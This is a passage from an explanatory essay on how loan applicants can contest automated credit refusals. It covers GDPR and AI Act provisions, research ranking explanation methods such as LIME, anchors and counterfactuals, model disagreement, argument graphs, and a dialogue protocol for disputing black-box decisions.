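| GDPR, Article 15 | an explanation of how the system used her data | yes, if the decision was automated |
| GDPR, Article 22(3) | human intervention, a chance to give her view, and a right to contest | yes, if the bank relies on a contract or her consent |
| AI Act, Article 14 | staff who are able to override the system | no, not before 2 December 2027 |
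| AI Act, Article 86 | an explanation of the system's role and the main elements of the decision | doubtful |

The 2026 regulation did not amend the GDPR. But White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act* explains that the regulation belongs to a wider package the European Commission published in November 2025. That package also included a proposal to reword Article 22 of the GDPR, and anyone with an ongoing dispute should check whether it has become law.

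### Four levels of challenge

An explanation can satisfy the law and still give the applicant too little to win with. In their paper of May 2026, Freiesleben and colleagues rank challenges by how strongly they support reversing a decision, and they judge the bank by its own aims. The bank wants to lend to people who will repay. It cannot know who will, so it estimates each applicant's chance of repaying and lends if the estimate is above a threshold. The ranking has four levels, with the strongest at the top:

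| Level | What the applicant shows | Evidence that can show it |
|---|---|---|
| Normative | the bank refused someone who would repay | relevant facts that the bank did not consider |
| Epistemic | her correct data, properly assessed, put her above the threshold | false data, or equally good models that disagree |
| Somewhere contestable | the bank decides wrongly about her or someone similar | counterfactuals, anchors |
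| Somewhere inaccurate | the bank's estimate is wrong for her or someone similar | LIME |

LIME fits a simple formula to a model's behaviour around one case and shows whether each fact raises or lowers the estimate. An anchor is a set of conditions that almost always fixes the model's decision, whatever the other facts are. People can compare these explanations, and counterfactuals, with their own sense of how lending should work.

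In a case drawn from data on 1,000 German borrowers, the model refused an applicant a loan of 1,344 but would have lent her 1,382. Two applications this similar should get the same answer, so one of the decisions must be wrong. The explanation doesn't show which one.

A simplified version of one of the paper's counterexamples shows why this matters. The bank lends if it estimates the chance of repayment at more than 50%:

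| | True chance of repaying | Model's estimate | Decision | Correct? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The applicant | 20% | 40% | refuse | yes |
| Someone slightly different | 26% | 52% | lend | no |

The applicant learns that a small change would have got her the loan. She has found a real error, but it was the decision to grant someone else a loan, so correcting it would not help her.

LIME gives the applicant even less basis for a challenge, because a wrong estimate doesn't always lead to a wrong decision. If the model estimates the chance of repayment at 80% when it is really 60%, the bank is still right to lend.

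These conclusions follow from the definitions, so they hold for any model. But the German example gives little evidence of how often such oddities occur, because Freiesleben and colleagues let the model overfit and picked the refused applicant who needed the smallest change. The model was right 68% of the time in testing, when lending to everyone would have been right about 70% of the time.

### Evidence about her own case

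Training a model involves arbitrary choices, such as the random numbers that start the process. Different choices produce models that are equally accurate overall but may give different decisions for the same applicant. Suppose a bank trains 100 such models, and 30 would approve an applicant's loan while 70 would reject it. If she deserves the loan, 70 of the models are wrong, and if she does not, 30 are. A model picked at random therefore has at least a 30% chance of being wrong about her, assuming her data are correct.

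The models' disagreement, unlike the counterfactual, is evidence about the applicant herself. It doesn't show that she deserves the loan, since the 30 models that would lend may be wrong. It seems a strong reason for a person to review her case but a weaker one for reversing the refusal. Even if every model refused her, the refusal could be wrong, because the models could all share the same mistake.

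The applicant has a stronger case if the bank used false data. If the bank trusts its model, and the corrected data would lead the model to approve her loan, the bank has no reason of its own to keep refusing. Freiesleben and colleagues therefore recommend that banks show applicants the data they used and let them try a limited number of other inputs. The Dun & Bradstreet ruling partly supports this, since it allows that telling applicants how different data would have affected the result may count as an explanation. It doesn't require a bank to reveal that other models would have produced a different result.

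The strongest evidence on their list is a relevant fact that the bank never considered. Parental leave could be one, if the bank recorded only that the applicant took a break. They offer a proof that considering more evidence never increases the expected number of wrong decisions, meaning loans to people who default and refusals of people who would repay, but the proof holds only if the bank's threshold is 50%.

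A bank might lend only when the chance of repayment is above 80%. If 100 applicants look identical, each with an 89% chance, it lends to all of them and is wrong about the 11 who default. New information then splits them into 50 who are certain to repay and 50 with a 78% chance. The bank now refuses the second group, although 39 of them would have repaid, so its wrong decisions rise from 11 to 39. The bank may still be better off, because a default can cost it more than a good loan earns. But applicants as a group cannot count on extra evidence to reduce mistaken refusals.

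An individual applicant can still submit whatever helps her. The bank has no model that takes account of why she took a break, so she has to persuade a person that the reason matters. The graph helps her because *p* identifies the step that her leave affects. However, *p* shows only that she is continuously employed in a fairer sense, while Freiesleben and colleagues want evidence that she is likely to repay. Their ranking would therefore give her no ground for a challenge if people who had taken parental leave did miss more payments. She could still object that it is unfair to hold parental leave against her, but Freiesleben and colleagues deliberately leave out ethical objections.

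### How far a counterfactual can take her

Huang and Grote, writing in August 2026, include such objections and ask only for enough evidence to trigger a review, not enough to overturn the decision. Much of the disagreement between the two papers comes from this lower standard. A counterfactual may show a serious possibility of error even if it proves nothing about the applicant herself.

Counterfactuals are most powerful in discrimination cases. A statement about the applicant's own case, such as "If you had been white, you would have been offered an interview", may be enough on its own to demand that an employer reconsider. In other cases, the applicant has to show more. One discrimination lawsuit concerned Kyle Behm, who has bipolar disorder and had been rejected by employers that used a personality test. He needed to know that a better test result would have got him an interview, but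 he also had to show that his disorder explained the result and did not affect his work.

A single decision has many counterfactuals, and getting the right one is the harder problem. A model might still reject a woman who isn't white if she were white or if she were a man, but accept her if she were a white man. To rule out discrimination, somebody has to test every combination of changes, which means 31 tests for five yes-or-no characteristics. A company that chooses which counterfactual to reveal can also pick a harmless one. The loan applicant might hear that a higher income would have got her the loan, which could be true, but she would learn nothing from it about parental leave.

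Counterfactuals are also a poor way to find errors in data. Huang and Grote describe Aisha, whose bank refuses her a mortgage because its records overstate her debt-to-income ratio. She would discover the mistake only if the explanation happened to mention that ratio and a limit she already met. Showing her the record would be simpler and more reliable.

One proposal is to let applicants put several questions of their own to the model, with help from a case worker who knows what to ask. The number of questions has to be limited, because enough answers could let someone copy the model or infer private information. All this costs money, and the proposal leaves open how much is acceptable.

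### Whether argument graphs do better

A graph that makes the decision avoids some of these problems. The loan applicant can read the arguments to find out whether the bank considered her sex, without having to test combinations. Any argument she defeats is also one that was used to decide her case.

But a fact can stand in for a protected characteristic. If more women than men take career breaks, the bank's definition puts women at a disadvantage even though no argument mentions sex. Showing this requires figures on how the rule affects men and women, which the graph for one applicant does not contain.

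A bank could also show the applicant only one of several branches that lead to refusal, just as it can be selective with counterfactuals. If the graph only imitates the bank's model, a strange argument in it might be a flaw in the imitation rather than in the model.

### Arguing with a bank that keeps its model hidden

*Contesting Black-Box AI Decisions* (Dignum, Michael and colleagues, 2025) proposes a way to contest a decision without looking inside the model. It separates explaining a decision from justifying it. A bank explains a refusal when it tells the applicant that it considered her age. To justify the refusal, the bank must show that its use of age follows an acceptable policy, for example that a borrower must be an adult and that the loan must end before she retires.

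The applicant and a bank representative take turns making arguments of three kinds. A supposition is a bare claim, which the other side can dispute simply by denying it. An association derives a claim from other claims, each of which the other side can then dispute. A perception reports something in the data, such as a date of birth on an identity card. Suppositions are the weakest kind and perceptions the strongest.

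In a dispute over a refused loan, the bank might start by supposing that it should refuse. The applicant denies this, which amounts to asking why. The bank replies that she is not continuously employed, and when she disputes that, it points to a break in employment in her file. She answers that the bank has wrongly counted parental leave as a break. If the bank has no stronger reply, she wins the appeal. Dignum and colleagues list this kind of misclassification as a ground for objection, alongside objections based on values, factual errors and the treatment of similar people.

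Somebody still has to decide whether the applicant's last argument is stronger than the bank's rule. Dignum and colleagues leave this to the context, such as an explicit exception in the bank's policy, or to a further round of dispute. The institution also decides which kinds of argument to allow, although they suggest that people should be able to contest that choice too.

The dialogue needs only the model's inputs and outputs, so it works with any model, but this also means the bank can win with a reason that played no part in the decision. If the model refused the applicant because of her postcode, the representative could still defend the refusal by citing her career break. That may be acceptable in a hearing about whether the refusal is permissible, but it would not satisfy the Dun & Bradstreet ruling, which requires an explanation of the procedure the company actually applied. An applicant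 needs both the hearing and the true explanation, since without the explanation she may never learn that her postcode was the reason. The proposal is a short sketch with no experiments, though a prototype of an automated arbitrator exists.

### A right to object and a duty to revise

None of the four legal provisions obliges the bank to lend to her, even if her argument is better than the bank's. Article 22(3) of the GDPR gives her the right to contest the refusal but does not define a successful challenge, so a bank employee could consider her objection and refuse her again. If her file is wrong, Article 16 of the GDPR entitles her to have it corrected, but not to the loan. Article 14 of the AI Act will require that the bank's staff be able to reverse the system's output, but lets them decide whether to do so. Article 86 of the same Act provides only for an explanation.

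An argument graph has the same gap. If the applicant adds *p* and the software recalculates, the graph no longer supports the refusal. But she gets the loan only if the bank has committed to following the result.

Dignum and colleagues would close the gap by attaching obligations to each way a dialogue can end. If the applicant wins because her file is wrong, for instance, the bank might have to correct it and decide again. If she wins because parental leave should not count as a break, the bank might have to grant the loan and change the rule for later applicants. If these obligations were published before anyone applied, she would know what each challenge could achieve.

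Freiesleben and colleagues rely instead on the bank's own principles. They reason that a bank that wants to lend to people who will repay should welcome evidence that it has misjudged an applicant. They concede that many real disputes are adversarial, which leaves it unclear who should supply the evidence and who should mediate. They also note that decision makers often have little incentive to hand over evidence that people could use against them. Banks have little incentive to publish a list of obligations for the same reason, so they will probably not do it unless a law or a regulator requires it.
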